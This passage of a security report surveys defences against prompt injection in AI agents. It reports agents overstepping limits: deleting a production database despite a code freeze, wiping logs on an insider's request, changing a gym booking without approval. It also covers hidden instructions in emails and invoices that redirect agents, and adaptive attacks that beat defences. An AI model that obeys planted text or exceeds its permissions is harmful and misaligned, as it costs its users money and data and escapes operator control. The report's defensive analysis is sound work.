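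2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and fetches the email. The planning model never sees the text.
3. A second, "quarantined" model reads the email and returns the date. It has no tools.
4. The interpreter stores the date with a label recording where it came from and who may read it.
5. Before the interpreter sends the message, a policy written in code checks the tool, the recipient and the labels, and allows or refuses the action.

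A hidden request for the rivals' prices fails because the quarantined model cannot fetch them and the program contains no step that does. The hidden text could still make the quarantined model return the wrong date, which CaMeL would then deliver to the intended recipient.

The labels matter when the program takes something more important from the email. If the buyer had asked the agent to send the date to the contact named in supplier C's message, an attacker could name a different contact. The agent would then use the correct tool with the wrong address. Separating the two models would not prevent this, but the policy can, because the label shows that the address came from an outsider. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) makes a similar point about sandboxes. If network rules allow an agent to send email, a plausible-looking message can carry confidential data out, so software also has to check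 where the message's contents came from.

Microsoft's FIDES relies more heavily on labels. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) describes a planner that uses taint tracking, in which anything derived from untrusted data inherits its untrusted label. FIDES can also hide selected information from the planner, so reading one suspicious email need not taint everything the agent does afterwards. The paper reports a "modest loss in utility" on AgentDojo. FIDES's guarantee covers data that the agent copies or transforms, which the paper calls explicit secrecy. An attacker might still learn something from a subtler signal, such as whether the agent used a certain tool.

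*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) proposes rules for building narrower agents. Under these rules, once an agent has read untrusted input, its design must make it impossible for that input to trigger any action with harmful side effects. The paper argues that general-purpose agents built on current models are unlikely to give reliable guarantees. It recommends limiting each agent to what its task requires, whereas CaMeL and FIDES are designed to preserve more freedom by tracking data while the agent works.

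### The cost in completed tasks

AgentDyn shows the drawbacks of these defences most clearly. The table gives Li and colleagues' results for agents running GPT-4o. Progent and DRIFT both restrict which tools the agent may use and update the restrictions as it works. DRIFT also uses a model to check for changes to the agent's plan. PromptGuard 2 is Meta's classifier.

| Defence | Tasks completed without an attack | Attack success |
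|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 38% |
| Spotlighting | 55% | 28% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 60% | 27% |
| PIGuard | 10% | 2% |
| Progent | 7% | 2% |
| DRIFT | 30% | 1% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% |

With only 60 tasks, small differences in the middle column mean little, but the large ones are hard to dismiss. Every defence that brought attack success below 5% also reduced the number of tasks the agent completed by at least two-fifths. PromptGuard 2 seems to do little harm when there is no attack. During an attack, it discards the whole text that contains the injection, including whatever the agent needed from it, and completed tasks fell from 60% to 21%.

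CaMeL scored zero on AgentDyn because it writes its program before reading anything, and every task there requires the agent to change its plan afterwards, which CaMeL was not built to do. It loses much less usefulness on AgentDojo. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a drop of about 20% there and finds that CaMeL uses roughly five times as many tokens, which makes the bill correspondingly larger. A company that mostly wants dates forwarded and invoices filed would lose far less usefulness than one that wants an agent to sort out whatever comes up.

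Some newer defences try to keep more of this flexibility. AttriGuard, developed by He and colleagues, reruns the agent with a version of the outside text that is less able to direct it. If the agent no longer proposes the same action, the outside text probably caused it, so AttriGuard blocks the action. AttriGuard stopped all fixed attacks and reduced usefulness by about 3%. Adaptive attacks on Gemini 2.5 succeeded 6.6% of the time, compared with at least 29.5% against the rival defences in that test.

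*APEX* (2026) turns the user's request into a contract before the agent reads anything, then compares each action with the contract. It reports no successful attacks on five of six benchmarks and a 0.56% attack success rate on the sixth. The contract cannot stop an attacker from influencing something the user has authorised, such as the wording of a reply. These results come from the systems' own developers, as did most of the near-zero attack success rates that Nasr and colleagues later overturned, so tests using an outside team's attacks would be more convincing.

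A simpler check can have almost no downside when the company already records who may do what. *NetInjectBench* (Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that help run computer networks. Attackers planted fake approvals and emergency orders in tickets and chat messages. With no defence, the agents took an unsafe action in 82.5% of 240 attack runs, and Spotlighting reduced this to 18%. A ban on all configuration changes reduced it to 5% but blocked every change that managers had properly approved.

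The researchers then had ordinary code look up each proposed change in the official approval record. This blocked every unsafe action and allowed every approved change. Zero failures in 240 runs is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 1.6%, and the experiment used small models that made only one decision each. It also assumed that attackers could not alter the approval record. That assumption is reasonable because companies already protect such records for other reasons, but many office tasks, such as replying to a customer, have no equivalent record.

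### Meta's Rule of Two

Designers can apply Meta's Rule of Two, published in October 2025, without building anything like CaMeL. The rule lists three properties: the agent processes untrusted input, has access to sensitive systems or private data, and can change things or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three in one session should be supervised, for example by a person who approves its actions.

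Meta's rule goes further than Willison's lethal trifecta because its third property includes any change the agent can make, such as deleting a file, as well as sending data out. Willison liked the rule but disagreed with Meta that an agent is safe if it combines only untrusted input and the power to change things. An agent that reads bug reports from strangers and can alter a public project's code may have no secrets to leak, but it could pass malicious code to thousands of users.

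The exception for supervision is also weaker than it looks, given how many testers in Anthropic's study approved a dangerous command. And the rule is about attackers, but no attacker was involved when PocketOS's database was deleted. The rule is still a useful first check, since a designer can apply it in a few minutes to identify the agents that need closer attention.

### Better models or tighter limits

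Prompt injection has succeeded less often against newer models, which is the basis for expecting better models to make it manageable. In Ma and colleagues' tests, AgentDojo's standard attack worked against Claude Haiku 4.5 only 0.3% of the time with no defence. Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed attacks from their contest on later models, and the attacks succeeded 58% of the time against GPT-4o but 23% against GPT-5 with extended reasoning. They also had a model write 500 new attacks based on the successful ones. Of these, 18% worked against GPT-5.4-mini and 2% against GPT-5.2. If the trend continues, prompt injection could become a risk like email fraud, which companies reduce and insure against but never eliminate.

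Li and colleagues warn that some of this progress may not be real, because newer models have probably trained on the standard attacks. The 500 new attacks also could not be adapted after a failure. The attacks in AgentRedBench could be, and they succeeded against even the most resistant of its eight models in about a third of the scenarios within five attempts.

The opposing view is that only limits on what an agent can do will be enough. The best evidence for it is the contrast between defences that try to recognise attacks, most of which failed when Nasr and colleagues attacked them, and defences that control where data can go. Ma and colleagues conclude that rewording an attack does not help against CaMeL if its policies are written correctly. That condition is hard to meet for a company with hundreds of tools. The other difficulty is the zero in the table above, because an agent that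 cannot adapt can be secure but useless.

The evidence favours hard limits on payments, deletions and access to the most confidential files, because losses can be very large, attackers can try many times, and a check by ordinary code is often little burden. No tested design is both secure and fully useful for open-ended work such as research or drafting, so companies that want agents to do this work will depend on the model's own resistance and should restrict what a mistake can affect. NetInjectBench's approval check shows that hard limits can coexist with open-ended work, since the agent could investigate a fault freely and met the check only when it tried to change something.

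The first view would be much stronger if a model operating a browser withstood hundreds of adaptive attacks by outsiders. Opus 4.6 fell far short, with a 57% failure rate after 200 attempts even with safeguards. Neither side has much evidence about slower attacks through an agent's long-term memory. Chu's survey of research up to April 2026 found no benchmark that tests for them.

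## Government guidance and security standards for AI agents

Six cybersecurity agencies from the US, the UK, Australia, Canada and New Zealand have advised companies to assume that AI agents may behave unexpectedly and to limit what they can do. Their guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), is the five countries' first joint cybersecurity guidance specifically about agents, according to Mayer Brown's *Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026). In the US, the NSA (2026) announced the guidance on 30 April and CISA (2026) on 1 May.

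The guidance has no legal force. The agencies illustrate it with invented scenarios rather than named incidents, so the guidance is weak evidence that any particular incident prompted them to act.

### Five categories of risk

The agencies sort the risks into five categories. One is privilege risk, which arises when an agent has more access than it needs, as in the purchasing example below.

Design and configuration risks come from how a company sets up the agent. In the agencies' example, a customer support agent checks its permissions only when it starts. An attacker who takes over an added scheduling component can therefore keep using the old approval to reach customers' accounts, then move on to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

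Behaviour risks arise when an agent pursues its goal in a way nobody intended. An agent told to maximise a system's uptime might turn off security updates because installing them requires a restart.

Structural risks come from the connections between agents. A small planning flaw could make several agents hand vague subtasks back and forth until the system runs short of computing resources. One agent could then invent an answer that the next treats as fact.

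Accountability risks concern what happens after a mistake. If several agents together approve a payment that turns out to be wrong, and each keeps its own logs, the company may be unable to work out which agent caused the error.

These categories overlap. In the agencies' main scenario for behaviour risks, an insider asks an update agent to install a patch and also "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent deletes the logs. The agent had permission to delete them even though the insider had no authority to order it, so narrower privileges would have prevented the loss.

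The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) applied the behaviour category to a reported case in August. An AI assistant had changed an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list without the user's approval and could not undo the removal.

### The purchasing agent in the guidance

The agencies illustrate privilege risk with a purchasing agent similar to the one that compared bids for steel brackets, but the attacker gets in a different way. A company lets the agent approve purchases and write to suppliers. To save effort, it gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews these permissions only when it deploys the agent. Other agents gradually come to trust its output.

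An attacker then takes over a low-risk tool that the agent uses and, through it, gains the agent's privileges. The agent is now a confused deputy, and the attacker can use it to change contracts and approve payments without setting off an alert. The attack is harder to discover because the logs show a trusted agent doing what looks like its normal work.

Several of the agencies' recommendations could interrupt this attack. An approved list of tools and versions might keep a tampered tool out. The company could also use one agent to read suppliers' messages and another to place orders, so that a tool connected to the first couldn't directly trigger payments. Checking permissions at every request would help less on its own, because the agent would still be allowed to approve payments. The company would need to remove that permission or have a person approve each payment.

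The agencies also want every agent to have its own identity, with unique cryptographic keys, so that other systems can recognise impostors. But here the attacker is using the real agent, whose keys would pass the check. A useful log would have to record who or what made each request as well as which agent carried it out.

### Low-risk tasks and reversible actions

In the guidance's most restrictive sentence, the agencies say organisations "should only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". They even suggest that companies consider dropping a low-value process before automating it. In their conclusion, they more mildly advise companies to start with low-risk tasks and expand gradually. They also recommend that several agents and a person approve any high-stakes action, which would be unnecessary if agents were never used for such actions. The most sensible reading is that companies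 should start with low-risk work and give an agent more access only after they have evidence that it performs well.

Taken literally, the sentence would exclude much of what companies already do with agents. Coding is the leading business use of AI by nearly a factor of ten, according to an analysis by the venture capital firm a16z cited by Help Net Security. Many companies consider their source code sensitive, and a coding agent with access to live systems is not low-risk.

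The agencies do not define "low-risk" but recommend classifying each action by its potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. By these criteria, drafting an email to a supplier is safer than sending it, and sending it is usually safer than paying an invoice.

Until security methods mature, the agencies want companies to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains". A company following this advice would accept a slower or less capable agent in return for being able to undo the agent's mistakes. Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions is an example of reversibility. Containment matters more for stolen data, because a company can't undo the theft. The agencies therefore list outbound network traffic, along with system resets and the deletion of critical records, among the actions that may need a person's approval. They add that the system's designers or operators,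 not the agent, should decide when approval is necessary.

The guidance is less helpful on which safeguards to trust, because the agencies recommend explicit "do-not-do" rules, filters for prompt injection and hard limits that an agent cannot override without ranking them. Lemkin's code freeze at SaaStr was a do-not-do rule, and the agent deleted the database anyway. A company with a limited budget should start with the hard limits.

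### How OWASP ranks risks to language models

The agencies warn that existing lists of threats to large language models (LLMs) may miss attacks unique to agents. One of the lists they mention comes from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit foundation. OWASP now has a separate list for agents, which the agencies include in their further reading. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) explains that the LLM list covers a model used as a component of an application, whereas the agentic list covers a model that acts through tools and keeps memories between sessions. A company that deploys a purchasing agent needs to use both lists.

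Hundreds of security practitioners contribute to OWASP's work on generative AI, and many of them work for companies that sell protection against the risks it lists. Steve Wilson, who founded the LLM list, is an executive at the security company Exabeam, and OWASP (2026) names several security vendors among the project's sponsors. These companies have an interest in making the risks look serious, although this does not explain why one risk ranks above another.

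The 2026 LLM list, published in August, puts prompt injection first, sensitive information disclosure second and excessive agency third. Excessive agency means giving a model more functions, permissions or autonomy than its task requires. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* gives the rest in order:

- supply chain risks
- data and model poisoning
- unbounded consumption, in which a model uses so much computing that it becomes very expensive or stops working for others
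- misinformation
- hidden context exposure, which includes leaks of the system prompt
- weaknesses in the numerical representations used for retrieval
- improper output handling, in which software uses a model's output without checking it.

Earlier editions of the OWASP ranking relied on practitioners' judgement. For 2026, OWASP also collected 7,714 incident records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harm from AI, of which ReversingLabs reports that 6,639 had enough detail to classify. The practitioners' vote counts for three-quarters of the ranking and the incident data for one-quarter, so that one unusual year cannot override the vote.

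Prompt injection came first in the vote, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that it would have dropped out of the top ten if OWASP had used incident counts alone. If OWASP had applied its weights to simple ranks, prompt injection would have averaged at least 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5, since it was at best eleventh by incidents. Sensitive information disclosure would have averaged 2 if it came second on both measures, as Invicti's account suggests, and would have taken first place. Prompt injection's first place therefore shows that OWASP did not weight simple ranks. OWASP presumably combines scores, so a large lead in the vote can outweigh a poor result in the incident data.

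OWASP attributes the low count to companies' hard work to prevent prompt injection, which it says means fewer successful attacks reach public databases. Invicti goes further and concludes that the defences are working, which is hard to reconcile with tests by Nasr and colleagues in which adaptive attacks beat most of the defences tested. Attackers may use prompt injection less often than easier methods, or victims may fail to notice it. Database maintainers might also record a successful injection under its result, such as a data leak. To choose between these explanations, OWASP would need to know how often attackers try prompt injection and how often successful attacks become public.

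Practitioners, by contrast, ranked misinformation near the bottom of their vote, but it appeared near the top of the incident record, and it rose only from ninth to seventh. The vote and the data agreed much more closely on excessive agency, which rose from sixth to third. Its ranking therefore has stronger support than prompt injection's. Excessive agency also covers losses without an attacker, such as the deletion of PocketOS's database.

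### The Top 10 for Agentic Applications

OWASP published its agentic list in December 2025. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) says the list is based on real incidents and expert views, but gives no formula like the one for the LLM list. OWASP consulted companies and public bodies including JPMorgan, Airbus, the insurance broker Marsh and the UK's financial regulator. An expert board with members from NIST, the European Commission and the Alan Turing Institute also reviewed the list, according to OWASP (2025).

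*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), a post announcing the list, matches six of the ten categories with named cases.

| Category | What goes wrong | Named case |
|---|---|---|
| Agent goal hijack | An attacker changes what the agent is trying to do | EchoLeak |
| Tool misuse and exploitation | The agent uses a legitimate tool harmfully | Amazon Q |
| Identity and privilege abuse | The agent inherits or gains too much authority | None |
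| Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | A tampered tool, model or connector affects the agent | GitHub MCP exploit |
| Unexpected code execution | The agent generates or runs unsafe code | AutoGPT |
| Memory and context poisoning | False stored information affects later tasks | Gemini memory attack |
| Insecure inter-agent communication | Someone forges or alters messages between agents | None |
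| Cascading failures | One error spreads through connected agents | None |
| Human-agent trust exploitation | A persuasive answer leads a person to approve harm | None |
| Rogue agents | A compromised or misaligned agent departs from its purpose | Replit |

Some of the matches are questionable. The Replit case, in which an agent deleted Lemkin's database, can be explained at least as well by an agent with too much access making a misjudgement as by a "rogue" agent. In the Amazon Q case, the destructive prompt never reached the agent, so no agent misused a tool.

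OWASP links prompt injection to six of the ten categories, according to Help Net Security, which does not name the six. The link is clearest in Sotiropoulos's definitions of goal hijack, tool misuse, unexpected code execution and memory poisoning, since planted text can cause each of them. Because one method of attack can lead to several kinds of harm, a company that treats prompt injection as a single category of risk may miss most of the places where it needs protection. The count does not mean that prompt injection causes 60% of incidents. Cascading failures can also start with an ordinary error, so stopping every injection would not prevent all of them.

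### From plausible threats to recorded incidents

Evidence for the agentic categories has grown since they were published. OWASP's 2025 report on agent security mostly listed plausible threats. According to Help Net Security, the 2026 edition, *State of Agentic AI Security and Governance 2.01*, links nearly every category to published flaws, vendor advisories or breach reports. One flaw, in widely used MCP software, could let an attacker run code remotely and scored 9.6 out of 10 for severity.

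A recorded flaw is stronger evidence than a hypothetical threat, but it may have no known victims, as with EchoLeak. The new edition is therefore better evidence that these attacks are technically possible in real products than of how much damage they have caused.

OWASP also argues that companies should merge their teams for AI safety, which deals with an agent's own failures, and AI security, which deals with attackers. It uses the Replit case to show that both can depend on the same permissions. The agent deleted a database, and an attacker who controlled the agent could have done the same. The argument is convincing for permissions, although someone still needs to specialise in detecting attacks.

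### NIST's work on agents and their identities

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes technical standards and guidance for the US government, and many private companies follow them voluntarily. In early 2026 it asked for public comments on securing AI agents and on how organisations should identify and authorise them. Crowell & Moring's *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026) lists NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative among developments that companies should expect to affect their compliance work.

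Identity is a difficult problem because an agent may act for one person, use another person's credentials and pass part of its task to a second agent. The system receiving the final request must identify which agent sent it and on whose behalf, and check whether that person could have authorised it. In January 2026, Sotiropoulos described the available methods as "emerging but immature", with many of the more complete systems tied to a single vendor.

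Companies can already apply some of NIST's older work. Its zero trust architecture, which the joint guidance recommends, requires systems to check each request instead of trusting it because it comes from inside the company's network. This would prevent an agent from gaining access just because another internal agent had called it. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is broader and helps an organisation identify risks and assign responsibility for them. Neither document gives buyers a minimum standard for resistance to prompt injection.

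### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and reviews an organisation uses to govern AI. To certify a company, an outside auditor checks whether its management system meets the standard within a stated scope. A certificate is therefore reasonable evidence that the company has a process for finding and handling risks such as prompt injection.

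The certificate does not show that the company's agent resists prompt injection. The standard sets no maximum attack success rate, and the auditor does not have to attack the product. A supplier could have a well-run process, decide that the remaining risk is acceptable and still sell an agent that follows a hidden instruction in an email. The certificate may also cover a different part of the business from the one that makes the agent.

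A buyer should ask for the certificate's scope and the "statement of applicability", in which the supplier lists the controls it has chosen and explains any it has left out. The buyer should also ask separately for the agent's security test results. These go out of date quickly, as seven of the agent projects OWASP tracks release updates at least daily, and the fastest averaged one every eight hours. An annual audit can check how a supplier manages updates, but it cannot test each version.

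### Who must report an incident

OWASP tracks 42 regulatory instruments in ten jurisdictions, but most companies that buy agents will have duties under only a few of them. The table lists the main groups each law covers and the reporting deadlines given by Help Net Security.

| Law | Who must report | First deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), EU | Banks, insurers and other financial firms | 4 hours |
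| NIS2 directive, EU | Mainly medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as energy, transport and health | 24 hours |
| RAISE Act, New York | Large developers of frontier models, the most capable AI models | 72 hours |
| SB 53, California | Developers of frontier models | 15 days |

DORA requires a firm to report a major incident within four hours of classifying it as major and within 24 hours of becoming aware of it. NIS2 requires an organisation to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026) by The Paypers. SB 53 has been in force since January 2026.

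Suppose a European bank's agent wipes a database and customers cannot make payments. If the incident is serious enough, the bank must report it under DORA, whether an attacker, the model or an engineer caused it. The model's developer would not normally have to report it under the New York or California law, because those laws cover critical safety incidents involving frontier models, not every customer loss. A furniture shop that used the same agent might have no duty under any of the four, although data protection law could still require a report if personal data leaked.

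The EU duties give banks and energy companies a reason to demand good logs and quick notice of incidents from their suppliers. These duties do less to reveal flaws that researchers find before anyone exploits them. For example, customers would not normally have had to report EchoLeak as an incident under DORA or NIS2.

The joint guidance and OWASP's lists do not impose such duties, but they can become binding if a buyer includes them in a contract or a public body adopts them as rules. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency has published numbered criteria for agentic systems, which call for safeguards that prevent agents from bypassing approvals.

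### Paperwork and shared terms

Checklists can encourage companies to document security instead of improving it. The law firm Crowell & Moring sensibly advises organisations to build "defensible records of risk mitigation". Such records can help a company defend itself in court, but they won't necessarily stop its agent from paying a fraudulent invoice.

Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, makes a more technical objection. He told ReversingLabs that companies will respond to OWASP's advice by adding more approval steps, even though an agent's behaviour is new each time it runs and nobody can inspect it in advance. He would rather have systems detect failures quickly, identify their causes and adapt. He also thinks restricting agents too much will make them worse at finding and fixing their own security problems.

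A review before launch cannot predict everything an agent will do, as Maccherone says, but a company can remove an agent's permission to delete a database without predicting its behaviour. Fast feedback is much more valuable for mistakes that someone can reverse than for those that no one can, such as sending customer records to a stranger.

The best argument for the lists is that they give buyers and suppliers common terms. Sotiropoulos and colleagues wanted theirs to provide a "shared language", and the 2026 LLM list includes an appendix mapping its risks to nine other frameworks. The mapping is necessary because the frameworks can classify the same incident differently. If an agent uses an overly powerful token to delete a live database, that could count as a privilege risk in the joint guidance, excessive agency in the LLM list, and either tool misuse or privilege abuse in the agentic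 list.

Shared terms help most when a contract turns them into requirements the buyer can test. A supplier could satisfy a clause requiring it to "address tool misuse" with a policy document. A better clause would require software to block any payment above a fixed sum until a named employee approves it, and require the supplier to show that the block works when the agent attempts such a payment.

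## The controls that buyers require and vendors supply

Private companies rarely publish their AI contracts, so public buyers give the clearest view of what customers demand. The US General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for federal agencies, put a contract clause for large language models into effect on 19 October 2026. According to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*, the model must give the government "commercially reasonable means to implement human oversight, intervention, and traceability". A system that works in several steps, as an agent does, must summarize the steps it records, including through an audit trail that administrators can search with their own software. The supplier must report, within 72 hours of discovery, any security incident that may affect government data, and may not train models on that data unless the contract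 allows it. The government can suspend use of the model at any time, according to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*.

The first draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), also required a reason for each choice of model and links to the sources behind each answer, with relevant excerpts. Industry criticised the draft's breadth, and GSA narrowed the clause. A supplier whose system records few steps could now meet the traceability requirement with a thin summary. The first draft did not mention prompt injection, although it required "reasonable" safeguards against unauthorised access to data.

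The final clause also leaves out much of what contractors' own employees do with AI, because it exempts a contractor's internal systems even if they incidentally process government data (Mondaq, *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements*, 2026). Other contract terms on handling government information still apply to those systems.

Many buyers use standard questionnaires instead of writing their own terms. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, released one of the longest, the *AI Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (AI-CAIQ) v1.1* (2026), on 23 June. It has 320 questions, and its section on model security lists prompt injection among the threats. The University of Massachusetts requires every supplier with an AI or machine learning product to complete HECVAT, a questionnaire for the university sector. EDUCAUSE's *HECVAT 4* (2025) announced a version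 with new questions about AI.

A completed questionnaire is usually the supplier's own account of its product. Cloud Security Alliance's *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI* describes a first level of assurance with no outside audit and a second that adds certification. A buyer that accepts the first level gets the supplier's written claims, which may help in a later dispute but are weak evidence that a control works.

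Insurers have begun to consider similar questions. Mondaq's *When AI Goes Off-Script* recommends that they ask whether a named person answers for each autonomous system, what keeps an agent within its permitted scope, and how the company finds shadow AI. Insurance Business' *How agentic AI raises fresh underwriting challenges in cyber insurance* quotes CyberCube, a cyber risk modelling firm, as saying that insurers are watching whether agents have least-privilege access and whether safeguards apply before agents act. But PYMNTS's *Is the Enterprise Insurance Market Agentic AI’s Hidden Ceiling?* says only that premiums and cover "may increasingly depend" on such controls. This is weaker evidence of demand than GSA's clause, which suppliers must accept to win the contracts it covers.

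### The controls on one invoice

Suppose an accounts department receives a PDF invoice for €48,000 by email and asks an agent to check and pay it. A hidden instruction in the file could make the agent send the money to a thief's account. Even without an attacker, the agent could misread the sum as €480,000. Or a clerk in a hurry could paste the invoice, with its confidential prices, into a private chatbot.

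The company first needs to know that the agent exists. Microsoft (2026) made Agent 365, its product for managing agents, generally available on 1 May. Its registry lists agents built with Microsoft's and its partners' tools, and a preview feature imports agents from AWS and Google. Another preview feature finds OpenClaw on Windows computers and lets administrators block the common ways it runs. Microsoft also planned a June preview that would show which connectors each local agent uses and which cloud resources it can reach. With it, an administrator might discover that the invoice agent can also open the payroll system.

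#### A separate identity and a credential that expires

If an agent uses a clerk's login, the payment system can't tell them apart. If the agent has its own identity, the company can let it read invoices and prepare payments but not edit suppliers' bank details. Microsoft's Entra software manages these identities. Its Conditional Access feature, which decides whether an employee may log in under the current circumstances, can also apply rules to agents.

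The agent can still become a confused deputy if it has wider permissions than its user. A clerk authorised to spend up to €10,000 could then get it to pay €48,000. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* therefore recommends that other systems carry out the agent's actions "in the context of that specific user", with the fewest privileges necessary. Here, the payment system should check the clerk's permissions as well as the agent's.

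Microsoft's *Defend against indirect prompt injection attacks* advises customers to grant an agent privileges only when it needs them and to remove them after each use. The invoice agent might receive a credential that works for one payment and expires after five minutes. If someone found the credential in a file the next day, as the PocketOS agent found its token, it would no longer work. But the instruction in the PDF would still take effect, because the agent reads it while the credential is valid.

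#### A gateway that checks each tool call

A gateway is software that sits between an agent and its tools and inspects each request before it runs. Microsoft Defender does this for agents built with Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building agents with little programming. *Protect Copilot Studio AI Agents in Real Time with Microsoft Defender* (Cohen, 2025) explains that Defender monitors the agents' tool calls and blocks an action if it detects suspicious behaviour, such as a known injection pattern. The agent then stops and tells the user, and the security team receives an alert.

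Defender can block a bad payment before it leaves, but only if it detects the attack, and it might miss a polite note saying that the supplier has changed banks. For payments, a company would do better to have ordinary code compare the account number with the supplier's record and the sum with the purchase order. This would catch an extra zero as well as a thief's account number, however the PDF is worded. The check relies on accurate records, so it would fail if a fraudster had already persuaded an employee to change the supplier's bank details.

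Some rules also require the gateway to track what the agent has read. IT Brew's *How to prepare as cyberinsurers incorporate AI risks* (2025) gives the example of a billing agent that reads a supplier's complaint and might send internal data in its reply. The suggested rule forbids an agent that has read an outside email from sharing sensitive data without approval. Sending a reply is harmless by itself, so a gateway that checked each tool call separately could not apply this rule.

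Agent 365's network controls can restrict agents, including those that run on employees' computers, to approved websites. That would make it harder for an agent to send the invoice to an attacker's server, but it would not stop a transfer to the wrong account through the company's usual bank, because the bank's website is on the approved list.

#### Logs, stopping and undoing

A useful log records who asked for the payment, what the agent read, which tool it called and how the gateway responded. According to Cohen, when Defender blocks an action, it combines the alert with related activity in email, devices and user accounts. An investigator could then trace the payment to the PDF and look for other invoices from the same sender. The log can also become a target, because it may contain the prices and account numbers the company wanted to protect.

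Stopping an agent is easier than undoing its work. Microsoft planned a preview in which Defender would block a coding agent on an employee's computer as soon as it behaved maliciously, and promised that administrators would soon be able to stop agents hosted by AWS and Google. But switching off the invoice agent at 10:05 does not bring back money it sent at 10:04. The company could hold every payment the agent prepares until the end of the day, much as Railway now delays deletions. The delay would matter little for an invoice due in a month but would be a nuisance for an urgent one.

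The controls do different things for the three failures in the example.

| Control | Hidden instruction changes the account | Agent adds a zero | Clerk uses a private chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Shows which agents read outside email | Shows which agents can pay | Finds some tools on company devices |
| Separate identity and short-lived credentials | Limit what else the attacker can reach | Help only if they include a spending limit | No effect |
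| Gateway | Blocks an account that is not on record | Blocks a sum above the order | Blocks only traffic that passes through it |
| Human approval | Works if the person checks the account | Works if the person checks the sum | No effect |
| Log | Helps trace related payments | Helps find the cause | Usually has no record |
| Delay before payment | Leaves time to cancel | Leaves time to cancel | No effect |

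The six controls help least with the failure in the last column, because five of them apply to an agent the company runs, which the clerk has bypassed. An approved chatbot with suitable data terms, together with DLP software, would do more about that failure than any of the six.

### What costs extra

Agent 365 costs $15 per user per month, or $180,000 a year for a company with 1,000 licensed users. Licensing School's *Agent 365 FAQs* (2026) explains that agents do not need their own licences, and that the product is also included in Microsoft 365 E7, which lists at $99 per user per month.

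Entra Diff's *Licensing Agent Id* (2026), which tracks changes to Microsoft's documentation, records that extending Entra's security features to agents requires Agent 365. Customers without an E5 or E7 subscription also need Entra ID P1 for Conditional Access and the separate P2 plan for ID Protection, which looks for signs that someone has compromised an account. These are optional purchases, and a company that buys them still has to write the rules.

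Other vendors build more of their controls into individual agents. Examples from the earlier cases are the authorisation requests that AWS turns on by default in Kiro, Anthropic's command classifier, OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, the second model that checks Chrome's agent, and Salesforce's list of trusted domains for Agentforce.

These controls work only within each vendor's own products, so a company that uses four vendors has four sets of settings to maintain and monitor for changes. Microsoft's Agent 365 is meant to solve that problem by managing agents from several vendors together. But its early controls for AWS and Google agents were mainly an inventory, and a company that uses it relies on Microsoft for one more important job.

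### When people approve without reading

In its guidance, Microsoft calls human verification of risky actions the last line of defence. Approval fatigue, in which people see so many requests that they accept them without reading, could make that defence very weak. The best measurement is still from Anthropic's study of coding agents, in which people refused 13.6% of dangerous commands. Adding a second, independent approver with the same refusal rate would raise the chance of at least one refusal to only about 25% (1 − 0.864²).

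The 13.6% alone does not show how much of the problem is fatigue. Some testers may have misunderstood the command, or assumed that nothing in a paid test could do real harm. An experiment that showed the dangerous request first to some people and fiftieth to others would measure fatigue more directly. The distinction matters because a company can reduce fatigue by sending fewer requests, but people who don't understand a request need a clearer one.

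Both changes are possible for invoices. If the department handles 400 a month and code can match 380 of them to a purchase order and a known bank account, a manager has to review only 20. The manager should then see a warning that the account number differs from the one on record, instead of a request to let the agent use the payment tool. The payment system should supply the details in that warning, because the text in the PDF could also influence the agent's summary. A manager who sees one such warning a day can review it much more carefully than a programmer can review dozens of cryptic commands.

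Under this arrangement, nobody looks at the 380 invoices that pass, so a supplier who bills for work it never did could still be paid if the sum and the account match. Companies usually deal with this old accounting problem by checking a sample afterwards.

### Who pays for the mistake

If €48,000 has gone to a thief, the customer has to recover it from the bank, a supplier or an insurer. There may be several suppliers, since one company may develop the model, another host it and a third build it into the accounting product. GSA's clause simplifies this for the government by making its direct contractor responsible for meeting the requirements, even if that contractor does not control the model, according to Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026). This duty is narrower than a promise to repay every loss an agent causes. FedScoop reports that GSA also capped the contractor's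 liability for decommissioning the system at 25% of the affected order if GSA terminates the contract for cause.

An indemnity is a vendor's promise to cover a customer's losses, but only from the claims it names. The best-known indemnities in AI concern copyright. Microsoft, for instance, has promised since 2023 to defend commercial customers who are sued for copyright infringement over Copilot's output, but that kind of promise doesn't cover a company's losses when its agent pays the wrong person.

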